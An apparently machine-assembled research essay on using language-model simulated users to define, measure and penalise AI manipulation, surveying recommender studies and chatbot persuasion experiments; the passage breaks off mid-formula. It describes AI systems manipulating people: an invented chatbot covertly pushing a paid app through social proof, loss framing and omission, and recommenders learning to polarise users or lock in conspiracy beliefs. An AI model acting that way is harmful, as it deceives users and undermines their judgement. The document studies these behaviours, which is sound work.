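# Language-model simulations of users as the human model in definitions of AI manipulation

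## Manipulation, bounded rationality and models of the user

Manipulation by an AI system is, roughly, influence that changes what a person believes, wants or does by getting around their judgement. This is hard to calculate because measuring influence requires an estimate of what the person would otherwise have believed or done. Researchers who study recommender systems, the software that picks which videos, posts or products a person sees, get this estimate from a user model. A user model is any function that predicts a person's responses, beliefs or preferences from what a system shows or says to them. Chatbots raise the same problem, and an obvious candidate for their user model is a second language model that plays the person.

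Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether mental health apps help people. The company behind the chatbot earns money from one paid app and has told the chatbot to promote it, in instructions the user cannot see. The chatbot's first answers are informative, explaining what the app offers, what it costs, and that people who used it in a trial reported less anxiety. The user replies that free breathing exercises and a daily walk are probably enough. The chatbot then says that most people choose the premium plan, that waiting could mean losing the progress the user has already made, and that a free trial is hardly a commitment. It repeats the trial result but leaves out that the trial compared the app with no treatment, not with free exercises. By the end, the user thinks paid tools work better than free ones and signs up.

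The conversation is invented, but the question, the commercial incentive and the belief come from an experiment in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026). In it, 1,035 people in the US and UK talked to a chatbot about everyday questions of this kind, and in some conditions the advice had an undisclosed incentive behind it. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the difference between the two ratings is the belief shift. The pressure in the story also follows tactics the researchers list, such as presenting one option as the default or asking for a small commitment first. The commercial setting is also plausible. In a shopping experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored product when the chatbot had instructions to promote one, compared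 with 26.8% when the chatbot only put sponsored items first and 22.4% under ordinary search placement. Most of the effect therefore came from what the chatbot wrote rather than from the chat format.

Most writers would call the first half of the app conversation persuasion and the second half manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) distinguishes the two by process. Rational persuasion has a transparent goal and works through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, so it succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it. Manipulation deliberately circumvents or weakens the person's capacity to reason, either by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information. The user can check the app's price and look up the trial, but has much less to check when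 told that most people pay for premium.

The line is less clear than that suggests. The chatbot had its sales goal from the first message, so on a strict reading even the opening facts fail the test of a transparent goal. Every sentence in the second half could also be true, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises the worry that purely informational influence may manipulate through the choice of which information to present. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) treats manipulation as a kind of persuasion, while other work contrasts the two. Below, "persuasion" on its own means rational persuasion. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

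### Four notions of manipulation

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that existing definitions draw on four notions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They were mainly worried about manipulation that a system learns without its designers wanting it. The app case is easier because it involves an explicit sales instruction, but it shows what each notion covers.

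A system's incentives come from its training. Training adjusts the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses what to show or say next, to raise a reward, a number that developers compute from signals such as clicks, watch time or approving ratings. The system has an incentive to change a person in some way if the change would raise its reward. One way to check for an incentive is to draw a causal diagram of the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the reward, and to look for a path from decisions to reward that runs through the person's state of mind. If sign-ups counted towards the chatbot's reward, such a path would run through the user's belief about paid tools. An incentive does not always lead to manipulation, since a system may never learn to act on it, and a randomly initialised system could in principle manipulate someone by chance. Carroll and colleagues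 still expect incentives to explain a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn in practice. They also point out that the incentive depends on the system's power to influence people. If nothing the chatbot wrote could change the user's belief, there would be no such path. Even an incentive, which looks like a fact about the machine, therefore depends on an assumption about how people respond.

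Requiring intent is meant to separate accidents from patterns. In the survey's usage, a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, which does not require consciousness. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose a more exact definition, roughly that a system intends an action if it took the action, had alternatives, and none of them had higher expected utility by the system's own world model and utility function. But nobody can simply read a language model's world model and utility function off the model. Without the intent requirement, though, a system that tried out actions during training and stumbled once on a covert, harmful and rewarding one would count as manipulative. In the app conversation, the pressure starts just after the user declines. If that happened across thousands of conversations, it would be decent evidence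 of intent.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues rely on it for much of the distinction between manipulation and other kinds of influence: someone who is aware of the influence and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded, and someone who is aware and does not assent is being coerced. But a person can be aware of some parts of the influence and not others. The app user knows that a machine is answering and can read the line about the premium plan, but does not know about the company's commission. Asking people afterwards whether they noticed anything is a poor test, because the question itself can prompt a yes. People also ordinarily call guilt trips and nagging manipulation, though neither is hidden. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) concede the point about guilt trips in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*,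 but still base their proposed legal definition on incentives, intent and covertness.

Judging harm requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. On one account that the survey cites, an action harms a person if and only if the person would have been better off, on balance, had nobody performed it. Someone then has to choose a baseline, which is the response, belief or preference that counts as free of manipulation. The person's state before the interaction is the simplest choice but a bad one, because people change all the time, often for the better. It would count the app user who learned something true from the trial result as a victim. Other researchers try to estimate how the person would have changed naturally, without the system. For a recommender, "without the system" could mean with random items, with a competitor's product or with no platform at all. Even a good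 estimate leaves a value judgement about whether the natural change is a suitable baseline, since a person's opinions might have become polarised anyway.

Legal drafting uses the same comparison. In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted amendments to the EU's AI Act, which Franklin and colleagues quote, covering manipulative techniques that cause a person to take a decision the person "would not have otherwise taken". A court applying such a clause would need some account of what the person would have decided without the manipulation.

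### Exploiting bounded rationality

A further view, which overlaps with these four, is that a system manipulates people when it exploits the limits of their rationality. Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s to replace the perfectly rational agent of economics, who has complete information about the options, perfect foresight and the means to work out the best choice. Real people decide with limited attention, memory and time, and with predictable biases. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) gives a recent version of this view, describing manipulation as influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgements. The second half of the app conversation fits this view well. The remark about most people relies on the user's tendency to accept defaults, the talk of lost progress relies on the dislike of losses, and the trial result works because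 few people in a chat will stop to ask about the control group.

*Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) applies this to recommenders. A new algorithm may get more clicks because it understands people's preferences better, or because it is better at exploiting their psychological weaknesses, for instance by placing an item beside a similar but worse one to make it look attractive. Neither clicks nor app sign-ups are enough to tell which of these happened.

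Telling the two apart requires a model of how people actually decide, not of an ideal reasoner. In a standard example, some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die. The two statements carry the same information, so a user model that assumed perfect rationality would predict the same choice under both and miss the wording's influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* separates descriptive theories, which predict the judgements people make, from normative ones, which set the standard for judging them. The bounded-rationality view of manipulation needs both a description of what the user does under pressure and with incomplete information, and a standard, such as what the same user would choose with more time, fuller information or neutral wording.

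Formal results about manipulation can depend heavily on how the user is modelled. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that offers products to a user who learns their quality slowly. That learning depends on "glossiness", the attributes that make a product look better than it is, and AI tools let the platform identify glossy products. If the gloss wears off quickly, consumers gain from the technology; if it lasts, the platform's manipulation leaves them worse off. A simulation in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) compares video recommenders given information about a user's preferences, the user's irrationalities, both or neither. This comparison requires specifying the irrationalities first.

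A better user model would not fix one weakness of this view. People constantly rely on shortcuts, mostly to their benefit. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects to the related idea that manipulation bypasses rationality, because trusting someone's testimony, or acting on a rule of thumb that another person has triggered, also bypasses it and need not involve manipulation. A graphic warning about smoking may work by fear and tell the smoker nothing new, but few would call it plain manipulation. So a user model could in principle show how much the line about the premium plan moved the user, and through which bias, without settling whether that influence was illegitimate.

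### Language models in the role of the user

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to be a helpful assistant. A simulated user is a user model in which a language model plays a person and writes that person's side of a conversation.

Researchers build simulated users in two main ways, and *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) includes both in its comparisons. One is to instruct an ordinary assistant model to behave like a user. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the most widely adopted version tells the model that it is role-playing a human with a certain intent and should avoid being too detailed, and it is popular because it is simple and requires no human data. The other is to train a model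 further on records of real people talking to chatbots, so that it learns to write the human's turns.

Either kind can represent a more specific person if a researcher gives the model a persona prompt, which describes someone's demographics, personality or views. A template in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) has slots for the user's goal, demographics and linguistic style, followed by the conversation so far, and asks for only the next message. In the app case, the persona might be a 42-year-old teacher who sleeps badly, writes in short sentences and distrusts subscriptions.

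A definition of manipulation depends mainly on whether the simulation changes its mind as the teacher would, and it can sound like the teacher without doing so. Some designers have begun to aim for this deeper match. The training method in *HumanLM* (2026) has the model describe underlying states such as beliefs and emotions before it writes the reply, because earlier simulators mostly imitated surface style. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a simulated user for assistants to practise with, on the grounds that off-the-shelf assistant models are too cooperative, too explicit and too alike when they play users. A cooperative simulated user might accept the free trial when the teacher would have closed the window.

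Researchers accept this risk partly because experiments on people are slow and expensive. Carroll and colleagues write that simulation is "cheaper, but has reduced validity". Another reason is that manipulating people in order to study manipulation is ethically fraught. Shen and colleagues ran their experiments as authorised deception with a full debriefing, and kept to mild scenarios, avoiding self-harm and other high-stakes topics. Simulated users allow researchers to study high-stakes conversations that would be unsafe for real people, but researchers will have the least human data for checking the simulation in those conversations.

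### Three jobs for a user model

A simulated user could serve a theory of manipulation in three capacities, which are easy to run together.

The simulated user could be part of the definition of manipulation. The chatbot's conversation about the app would then count as manipulative because it moved the simulated user further than some baseline conversation would have. If the simulated user responds to pressure in a way no human does, the definition is wrong, and the error can't be detected from the definition alone.

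A simulated user could instead measure manipulation that someone has defined in other terms, for example by the belief shifts of real people. Researchers could then check its results against human participants. The case for this use is fairly strong, because looking for suspicious tactics in a transcript does not reliably show how the conversation affects a person. Researchers have to ask people or predict their responses. In studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Of the nine automated ratings of manipulation and persuasion that Shen and colleagues tried, only a general rating of persuasiveness tracked the size of belief shifts, and only weakly.

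The remaining use of a user model is in a manipulation penalty, which developers subtract from a system's training reward in proportion to the manipulation they measure with the model. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed the equivalent for recommenders. Before deployment, developers would estimate how a policy would shift users' preferences, evaluate whether the shifts are unwanted, and train the system to avoid those that are. Errors in the user model matter more in a penalty than in measurement alone, because training rewards the chatbot for any sales talk that works on people but not on the simulated user.

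A simulated user can be accurate in one respect and wrong in another. It might match the average response of a thousand people who ask about mental health apps but be wrong about the teacher, or it might write just as the teacher writes but be wrong about what would change the teacher's mind. The question in what follows is how accurate a simulated user must be, and in what respects, before it can be used to define manipulation, measure it, or penalise it in training.

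## How definitions for recommender systems use a model of the user

Researchers have developed definitions of manipulation most fully for recommender systems, and the two described here rely on a model of the user. Zhu and colleagues score a recommender by how far it draws clicks towards items that people did not originally favour. Carroll and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on preference shifts, estimate what people would have come to prefer under a different recommender and penalise deviations from those preferences. The user models in both papers are much simpler than a language model. They take lists of items as input and output click probabilities, and they can't be used for conversation.

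### The Mirror benchmark

In their Mirror framework, Zhu and colleagues assume that a click truthfully reflects what the user prefers at that moment. They define manipulation as a change in the user's preferences during the interaction that brings the platform more revenue, such as clicks or purchases. They judge the recommender by its consequences, so its intent doesn't matter. Under this very broad definition, a music service manipulates someone if it introduces them to jazz and they then happily play it every evening.

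The user model in Mirror is the "action model". It takes a user's features, an item, and the whole list containing that item, and outputs the probability that the user clicks on the item. The list has to be an input because the same item can attract more clicks when it appears beside a worse one. Any function with these inputs and this output can serve as the action model, whether it is a set of handwritten rules or a neural network trained on click records.

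Before the recommender acts, the researchers show the action model each item in a list by itself and record the click probability. They treat this probability as the user's initial preference for the item, and the items with the highest probabilities as the user's favourites. They show items singly because Mirror covers only two routes of manipulation, the arrangement of items within a list and the order in which a user sees them over time. A new user shown a single item sees no other items and has seen none before, so neither route can affect the click probability.

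This baseline may not be neutral. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research suggesting that people often form their preferences when asked, and that their answers depend on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. On that view, asking people to judge items one at a time also shapes their answers. It also suits some items poorly, because many people have no firm opinion of a laptop until they compare it with another.

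Once the favourites are fixed, Mirror uses two measures for each list the recommender shows. The click-through rate (CTR) is the average click probability across the items in the list. The favourite click-through ratio (FCTR) is the share of expected clicks that go to favourites. Suppose a list of ten items has a CTR of 0.30 and an FCTR of 0.60. The user then makes three clicks on average, 1.8 of them on favourites. If a new arrangement raises CTR to 0.40 and lowers FCTR to 0.40, the platform gets four clicks on average, but clicks on the user's original favourites fall to 1.6.

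Mirror compares the recommender's ranking with an "unbiased ranking" of the same items, in which the click probability, calculated from the user's initial features, never rises from one position to the next. Several orders may satisfy this condition, so Mirror uses the lowest FCTR and the highest CTR found among them, which favours the recommender. The experiments depart slightly from the formal definition, which uses click probabilities within the list. Their "unbiased" policy instead sorts items by their scores when shown alone, and this can produce a different order because those scores don't reflect the effects of position and neighbouring items.

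The Manipulation Score combines the two measures. Write F and C for the FCTR and CTR of the recommender's list, and F₀ and C₀ for those of the unbiased ranking:

score = exp( max[ (F₀ − F) / (F₀ + F), 0 ] + max[ (C − C₀) / (C + C₀), 0 ] )

In the example, the favourites term is (0.60 − 0.40) / (0.60 + 0.40) = 0.20, and the revenue term is (0.40 − 0.30) / (0.40 + 0.30) ≈ 0.143. The score is exp(0.343), or about 1.41. A score of 1 means no manipulation, and the maximum is e², about 7.4. Zhu and colleagues write that the score correlates positively with FCTR and negatively with CTR, but their formula does the opposite, giving a higher score when users click on a smaller share of favourites and when they click more overall.

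The formula is also looser than the definition it is based on, because a change in either term alone can raise the score. If CTR rises from 0.30 to 0.40 while FCTR stays at 0.60, the score is about 1.15, even though clicks on favourites rise from 1.8 to 2.4, which most people would call better service. If FCTR falls from 0.60 to 0.40 and the platform gains no clicks, the score is about 1.22, even though the definition requires a gain in revenue.

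Mirror has a second metric, Preference Shift, for recommendations that run over many rounds. After each round, the researchers put every item to the action model alone again, with the user's updated features, and rank the favourites. They compare this ranking with the initial one by rank-biased overlap, which measures how many items the two lists share in the top one, top two, top three and so on, with the most weight on the top. Preference Shift is 1 minus the overlap, so it is 0 if the favourites have not changed and 1 if the two lists have nothing in common.

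### What the benchmark found

Zhu and colleagues begin with a hand-written action model of a user choosing between ways to travel. One option is slow and cheap (time 0.8, price 0.2), another is fast and expensive (time 0.1, price 0.8), and a decoy is slower and more expensive than the cheap one (time 1.0, price 0.4). The artificial user minimises regret, which grows with each respect in which another visible option is better. Under this model, a user who sees only the cheap and fast options clicks on the fast one with probability 0.39 and the cheap one with probability 0.35. If the user also sees the decoy, the probabilities fall to 0.24 for the fast option and 0.33 for the cheap one, so the user is now more likely to click on the cheap option than the fast one.

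The flip counts as manipulation only because the fast option is the user's favourite. The regret formula can't establish that, because an item shown alone has no rivals and so causes no regret. The researchers therefore assumed a separate rule for single items, in which the user gives time and price equal weight and the fast option scores 0.525 to the cheap option's 0.50. If the rule gave price a fifth more weight than time, the cheap option would be the favourite. The decoy would then be steering the user towards their favourite, and the flip would not count as manipulation.

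The researchers test what standard recommendation algorithms learn from data generated by two extreme policies. One always ranks by users' initial preferences, and the other uses the action model to choose the order that gets the most clicks. The researchers train the algorithms on mixtures of the two datasets in different proportions, then have them make recommendations to the same artificial users.

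In an experiment with 35,000 queries from web search records, the click-maximising policy had a higher click-through rate (CTR) than the unbiased policy, 0.232 against 0.196, but a smaller share of its clicks went to favourites (an FCTR of 0.55 against 0.84). Its Manipulation Score was 1.38. Algorithms trained on an even mixture of data from the two policies scored much lower, between 1.12 and 1.15. As the share of click-maximising data grew, the algorithms generally drew more clicks and a smaller share of those clicks went to favourites, so a recommender can learn to manipulate from an earlier recommender's logs.

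Zhu and colleagues also conclude that algorithms that consider a whole list at once, such as SetRank, manipulate more than algorithms that score each item separately. Their evidence is mixed. SetRank scored higher than DeepFM, which handles items separately (1.138 against 1.122), but LambdaFM, which also does, had the highest score of the three, 1.154. The researchers explain that LambdaFM lowered FCTR without winning as many clicks as SetRank, so its departures from users' preferences were not effective manipulation. This distinction is sensible, but the score doesn't capture it.

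The results over many rounds were similar. With an action model trained on logs from games released by NetEase, the recommender BERT4Rec had a CTR of 0.457 when it ignored the user's latest clicks and 0.495 when it used them. FCTR fell from 0.69 to 0.61, and Preference Shift rose from 0.756 to 0.769. However, a policy that ranked items only by users' initial preferences still produced a Preference Shift of 0.650. Most of BERT4Rec's shift would have happened under this benign policy too, so the raw figure is not very informative unless the baseline is subtracted, as it is in one of Zhu and colleagues' charts. When most of the training data came from the unbiased policy, the pattern reversed, and the algorithms that ignored recent clicks were more manipulative.

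### Why a recommender would learn to shift preferences

Mirror measures the effect but doesn't explain its cause. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) explain the incentive. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to raise its total reward over time, so a recommendation can add to that reward immediately, through a click, or later, by changing the user's opinions in a way that makes future clicks more likely. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the second method user tampering.

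They also give a test for whether a recommender acts on this incentive. The test compares the recommender's policy with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. The recommender acts on the incentive if the two policies make different recommendations in at least one situation. Applying this test requires a model of users, because the recommender must be retrained on people it cannot influence, and no real people are like that.

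In their simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, choosing each time from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. There are five artificial users, and those with a political leaning become more likely to click on their own side's articles after seeing the other side's. The trained recommender first identifies which way a user leans. It then shows mostly opposing articles, which get few clicks, and in the second half of the session it earns more reward by showing the now more partisan user articles from their own side. It does not try to polarise the centrist user. A simpler policy, which tried sources at random for a while and then repeated whatever had worked, earned similar rewards, yet training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy. The researchers built the polarisation effect into the artificial users, loosely following studies of social media. The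 result therefore shows that this kind of training finds such an effect where it exists, but not how strong the effect is in real audiences.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that the incentive to influence users depends on whose judgement supplies the reward. Engagement reflects the user's preferences at the time of each click. In their toy example, a recommender can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure is worth −100, because Bob doesn't want it, but it makes him a believer, and each later exposure is worth +100. Over any run longer than two steps, converting him maximises total reward, because most of the exposures are scored by the preferences he has after he converts.

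### Estimating preferences that nobody can observe

To penalise a policy for changing people's preferences, a developer has to know what those preferences are and how they would change. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes two broad ways to model this change. Researchers can take a model from existing work, such as psychology or the mathematics of how opinions spread, or learn one from data. The method that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 learns the model from data, but it requires one large assumption.

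In this setup, a user's preferences at time t are a vector uₜ, a list of numbers, and each item is a vector x of the same length. The user's engagement with an item is the dot product x·uₜ, which is high when the two vectors point the same way. Unlike in Mirror, clicks and preferences are separate. The recommender logs the lists it showed and the items people chose, but not their preferences, which it cannot observe.

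The main assumption is the choice model, a formula for how likely a user with given preferences is to pick each item. Carroll and colleagues use a standard one from economics, in which the probability of choosing an item rises exponentially with the engagement it offers and is weighted by how common that type of item is in the list. Another parameter sets how consistently the user picks the best match. They argue that some such assumption is almost unavoidable. Without it, the method would have to infer from the choices alone both what people want and how their preferences lead to choices.

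Given the choice model, the researchers can learn how preferences change. A neural network reads a user's history of lists and choices and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice model uses this distribution to predict the next choice, and training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the logged choices. Training doesn't compare the predicted preferences with the user's actual preferences. Different distributions over preferences can imply exactly the same choices, and the researchers acknowledge that the right one may then be impossible to identify, although this caused no trouble in their experiments.

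The trained network can then simulate users under a new recommender policy that nobody has deployed. The network estimates a user's preferences, the new policy picks a list, the choice model samples the user's choice, and the researchers add the list and the choice to the history and repeat. Averaging over many runs gives a forecast of how the new policy would change people's preferences.

A forecast starts from the present, however, when earlier recommenders may already have changed the user. To judge a policy's whole effect, Carroll and colleagues also want to know how the same user's preferences would have developed under another policy from the beginning. Logs don't contain this information, so they estimate it in two steps. One network infers the user's initial preferences from later choices, and another predicts how those preferences would have developed under the alternative policy.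 Some information is lost because the first network recovers only the initial preferences, not the rest of the user's state of mind.

### Safe shifts and the penalty

Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" in preference that they somewhat trust, and treat large departures from these as suspect. They don't try to say which changes are bad. This approach is deliberately cautious, and it will penalise some harmless policies.

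The simplest safe shift that Carroll and colleagues propose is no shift at all, which makes the user's initial preferences the baseline. They call this proposal very crude, and their 2024 paper shows that it can go badly wrong through what they call reward lock-in. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system first learns his preferences, a recommender that keeps optimizing for those preferences will keep recommending conspiracy content to him.

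The other baseline is the "natural preference shift", which is ideally how a person's preferences would develop if they could see and take in all the available content, without a recommender selecting a small part of it. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so the 2022 paper substitutes a user who receives random items. The resulting shift is hard to call natural. Random items aren't chosen to influence people, but people still react to whatever they happen to see, and they might not put up with a random feed for long.

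To measure how far a policy's effect departs from a safe shift, the researchers take the items that users chose under the policy and value them twice, by the preferences the users actually had and by the preferences they would have had under the safe shift. Writing sₜ for the safe preferences, the distance is

D = Σₜ E[ xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·sₜ ]

where E is the average over the choices users might make. In their experiments, preferences and items are directions on a circle, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a user starts at 130°, the recommender moves them to 270°, and they choose an item at 270°. The item is worth 1 to the user as they now are and cos(140°), or about −0.77, to the user as they were, so this step adds 1.77 to the distance from the initial preferences. The measure considers only items that the user picked. A change of taste in things the recommender never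 shows would not register at all.

The manipulation penalty subtracts two such distances from total engagement, one from the initial preferences u₀ and one from the natural preferences nₜ. Each distance contains the engagement term xₜ·uₜ, so the expression simplifies, and at every step training maximises the expected value of

xₜ·uₜ + a(xₜ·u₀) + b(xₜ·nₜ)

with weights a and b that the developer chooses. The recommender has to offer things that three versions of the user would like: the present one, the original one, and the one who grew up on a random feed. Carroll and colleagues gave all three equal weight, which is the same as subtracting a third of each distance.

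### The experiment

The test used artificial users whose true preferences the researchers knew. Their preferences start near 130° and, following a theory from economics, drift towards those they expect their feed to satisfy. Users with preferences around 80° or 270° choose more predictably, which makes them easier to please, and this effect is stronger at 270°. A random feed lets preferences drift towards 80°, while a recommender trained for long-run engagement pushes them to 270°. The researchers generated 10,000 interaction histories of ten steps each, under mostly random or near-random policies, and used 7,500 of them to train the user model.

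The recommenders were trained by reinforcement learning, with and without the penalty. Some trained directly on the true users, which would be risky with real people, and others only inside the learned user model. The table gives the three parts of the objective and their sum, where higher is better.

| Policy | Scored by | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
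| No penalty, trained on true users | True users | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Penalty, trained on true users | True users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| No penalty, trained in learned model | True users | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| No penalty, trained in learned model | Learned model | 6.49 | −0.80 | 1.48 | 7.17 |
| Penalty, trained in learned model | True users | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |
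| Penalty, trained in learned model | Learned model | 5.78 | 4.94 | 4.41 | 15.15 |

With the true users available for training, the penalty raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05. Some rise was expected, since the penalised recommender was trained to increase that sum. The fall in engagement, from 7.49 to 5.28 or about 30%, is more informative. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

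The learned model was good enough to train a policy in. A penalised policy trained only in the model scored 15.52 with the true users, nearly as much as one trained directly on those users. The unpenalised policy trained in the model scored 3.36. This is the paper's best evidence that a penalty can work without anyone observing preferences.

The learned model was much worse at judging the policy that did the damage. It gave the unpenalised policy trained in it a value of 7.17, more than twice the true value of 3.36. Its estimate of engagement was almost exactly right (6.49 against 6.40). Of the 3.8 points of error, 3.3 came from the natural preferences, which it estimated at 1.48 when the true value was −1.83. So the model accurately predicted what users would enjoy under the policy, and was mostly wrong about what they would have enjoyed without it. The data should have made that second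 prediction easier, because so much of it came from policies resembling the random feed, whereas a company's own logs would come mainly from recommenders built for engagement. The model still ranked the penalised policy above the unpenalised one, and training relies on that comparison.

Carroll and colleagues also gave the method a mildly wrong choice model, and its estimates of preferences stayed fairly accurate, though larger errors made the results worse. A wrong choice model also predicted choices less accurately. Developers could check those predictions against real data, but they have no such check for the estimated preferences. The researchers add that real people's preferences depend on beliefs about the world, which their artificial users lack, and that they chose a setting in which a recommender could gain from manipulation.

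Even a perfect user model would not settle which baseline to use. The 2024 paper compares eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve, and finds that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system often does best by doing nothing. It also points out that one can change the story in Bob's example so that the influence looks welcome, without changing the mathematics. A developer therefore can't tell from the numbers alone whether Bob has been misled or educated.

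### What a user model has to answer

Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, describe models of this kind in terms of an internal state, a rule for how the system's output changes that state, and a rule for how the state produces behaviour that someone can observe. The definitions above need all of these, and they put the following questions to a user model:

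- What will this person do when the system shows them this? Mirror's action model and the choice model of Carroll and colleagues both answer this, and ordinary logs can test the answer.
- What does the person want now? A log narrows this down without settling it. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who click on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the photos. Their records are identical, but they will react differently to an article about national politics.
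- What did the person want before the system had any influence on them? Records usually begin once the person is already a user.
- How would the person's preferences change under a policy that nobody has deployed? A developer could deploy it and find out, but the point of the estimate is to avoid that.
- What would this same person want today if they had met the baseline policy instead?
- How would the person judge the same options without the arrangement that may have swayed them, for example one at a time?
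- What policy would the system have learned if people were immune to its influence?

Even a long log of someone's behaviour cannot show what that person would have wanted under the baseline policy, because each person lives through only one history. Researchers can randomly assign people to two recommenders and measure the average difference between the groups. This can show whether a user model is right on average, but not what a particular member of one group would have wanted in the other. Dean and colleagues add that some models contain quantities that cannot be determined from observable data at all. The same questions arise in a conversation, where a message replaces the list of items and a reply or a change of belief replaces the click.

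All of these studies used artificial users. Those in Zhu and colleagues' log-based experiments are neural networks trained to imitate recorded clicks, although the paper concludes from them that "real users can also be heavily manipulated". The network for the search experiment processes a page from the top down, so a document shown alone gets the same click probability as it would in first place on a full page. Mirror's initial preferences for these users are therefore guesses based on how people treated the top result of a longer list. Carroll and colleagues based their users on economic theory, and Kasirzadeh and Evans defined theirs by a few probabilities and a rule for polarisation. An advantage of artificial users is that their true preferences are known. Carroll and colleagues could find the gap between 7.17 and 3.36 only because they had defined the users themselves.

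## Putting a simulated user into the definition

The user models built for recommenders do not work for conversation. Mirror's action model takes items described by a fixed set of features and outputs only the probability of a click. A chatbot can write any sentence, and two sentences that describe the same offer, such as "a free trial is available" and "a free trial is hardly a commitment", can put different pressure on the user. The user's reactions are just as open-ended. The teacher from the app case might ask about the price, change the subject, or sign up and cancel a week later. If a developer sorted messages into a few dozen types and modeled the response to each, the sorting would discard details that create much of the pressure in the app conversation.

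A language model accepts any text and replies in text. A researcher can stop it at any point and ask how much it agrees with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researcher can also run the same simulated user through two different conversations from the same starting point and compare the results. This is impossible with a real person.

Some recommender research already uses language models to simulate users. In *Towards Recommender Systems LLMs Playground (RecSysLLMsP)*, Bojić, Dodevska and colleagues (2024) had a language model play the users of a social network. Each profile has a short biography, a list of interests and ten ratings from 1 to 7. The personality ratings stay fixed, while political attitude, social connectivity and emotional reactivity can change as the user reads. In a preliminary test, three profiles each saw 90 posts, divided equally between a feed that matched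 their views, one that diverged from them and one that mixed the two. The matching feed got the most engagement. Unlike a click model, these simulated users read the posts and can write comments, but the recommender only selects what they see. Bojić and colleagues left the comparison with real users to future work.

### Observer, role-player or voice

A language model can serve as a user model in three ways. As an observer, it reads a finished transcript and predicts how much the person's belief changed. Shen and colleagues tested this on their conversations with real people and found that predicted and actual belief shifts had correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, and that the predictions were systematically miscalibrated. The miscalibration matters as much as the modest correlation, because if an observer always predicted a third of the true shift, its predictions would correlate perfectly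 with the true shifts, but most manipulative conversations would fall below any fixed threshold. An observer also needs a conversation to read, so by itself it can't test a chatbot that nobody has talked to yet.

When the language model role-plays the user, it writes the person's turns and then reports its belief. Developers can use it to test a chatbot before deployment, but the simulated user affects what the chatbot says as well as how the conversation ends. Akbulut and colleagues generated dialogues with simulated participants alongside their human experiments. When they told the chatbot to use manipulative tactics, 64.5% of its replies to simulated participants contained at least one such tactic, compared with 30.3% of its replies to real people. When they gave it only a covert goal, the figures were 22.3% and 8.8%. They think this is probably because simulated and real participants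 behave differently in conversation. They also note that they could prompt the chatbot more adversarially because no real people were exposed, which might explain part of the gap.

The person who writes a simulated user's prompt also decides how easily that user gives in. Akbulut and colleagues wrote four personas, combining high or low expertise with high or low resistance, and told the low-resistance ones that they tend to accept the assistant's advice. Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, tell the simulated user that it has a 30–60% probability of wavering when the chatbot targets its weaknesses. In one prompt from *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), the user's beliefs and values change "slowly and only with genuine justification". If a simulated user followed this instruction, the remark that most people choose premium would not sway it, and very little would count as manipulation under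 a definition based on its beliefs.

The third option is to store the belief outside the language model. A separate program keeps the belief as a number and updates it by a rule after each message, and the language model only puts the current belief into words. The political attitude in Bojić and colleagues' profiles is a simple version of this. Researchers can inspect such a rule and fit it to data from people, whereas a role-player's susceptibility is spread across its prompt and training. Free-form messages still have to be converted into inputs for the rule, usually by another language model.

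### From belief shift to excess shift

Write b₀ for the belief that the simulated user states before a conversation and b(c) for the belief it states after conversation c. The belief shift is

shift(c) = b(c) − b₀

Now let c* be a baseline conversation, which the developer takes to be free of manipulation. The excess shift is

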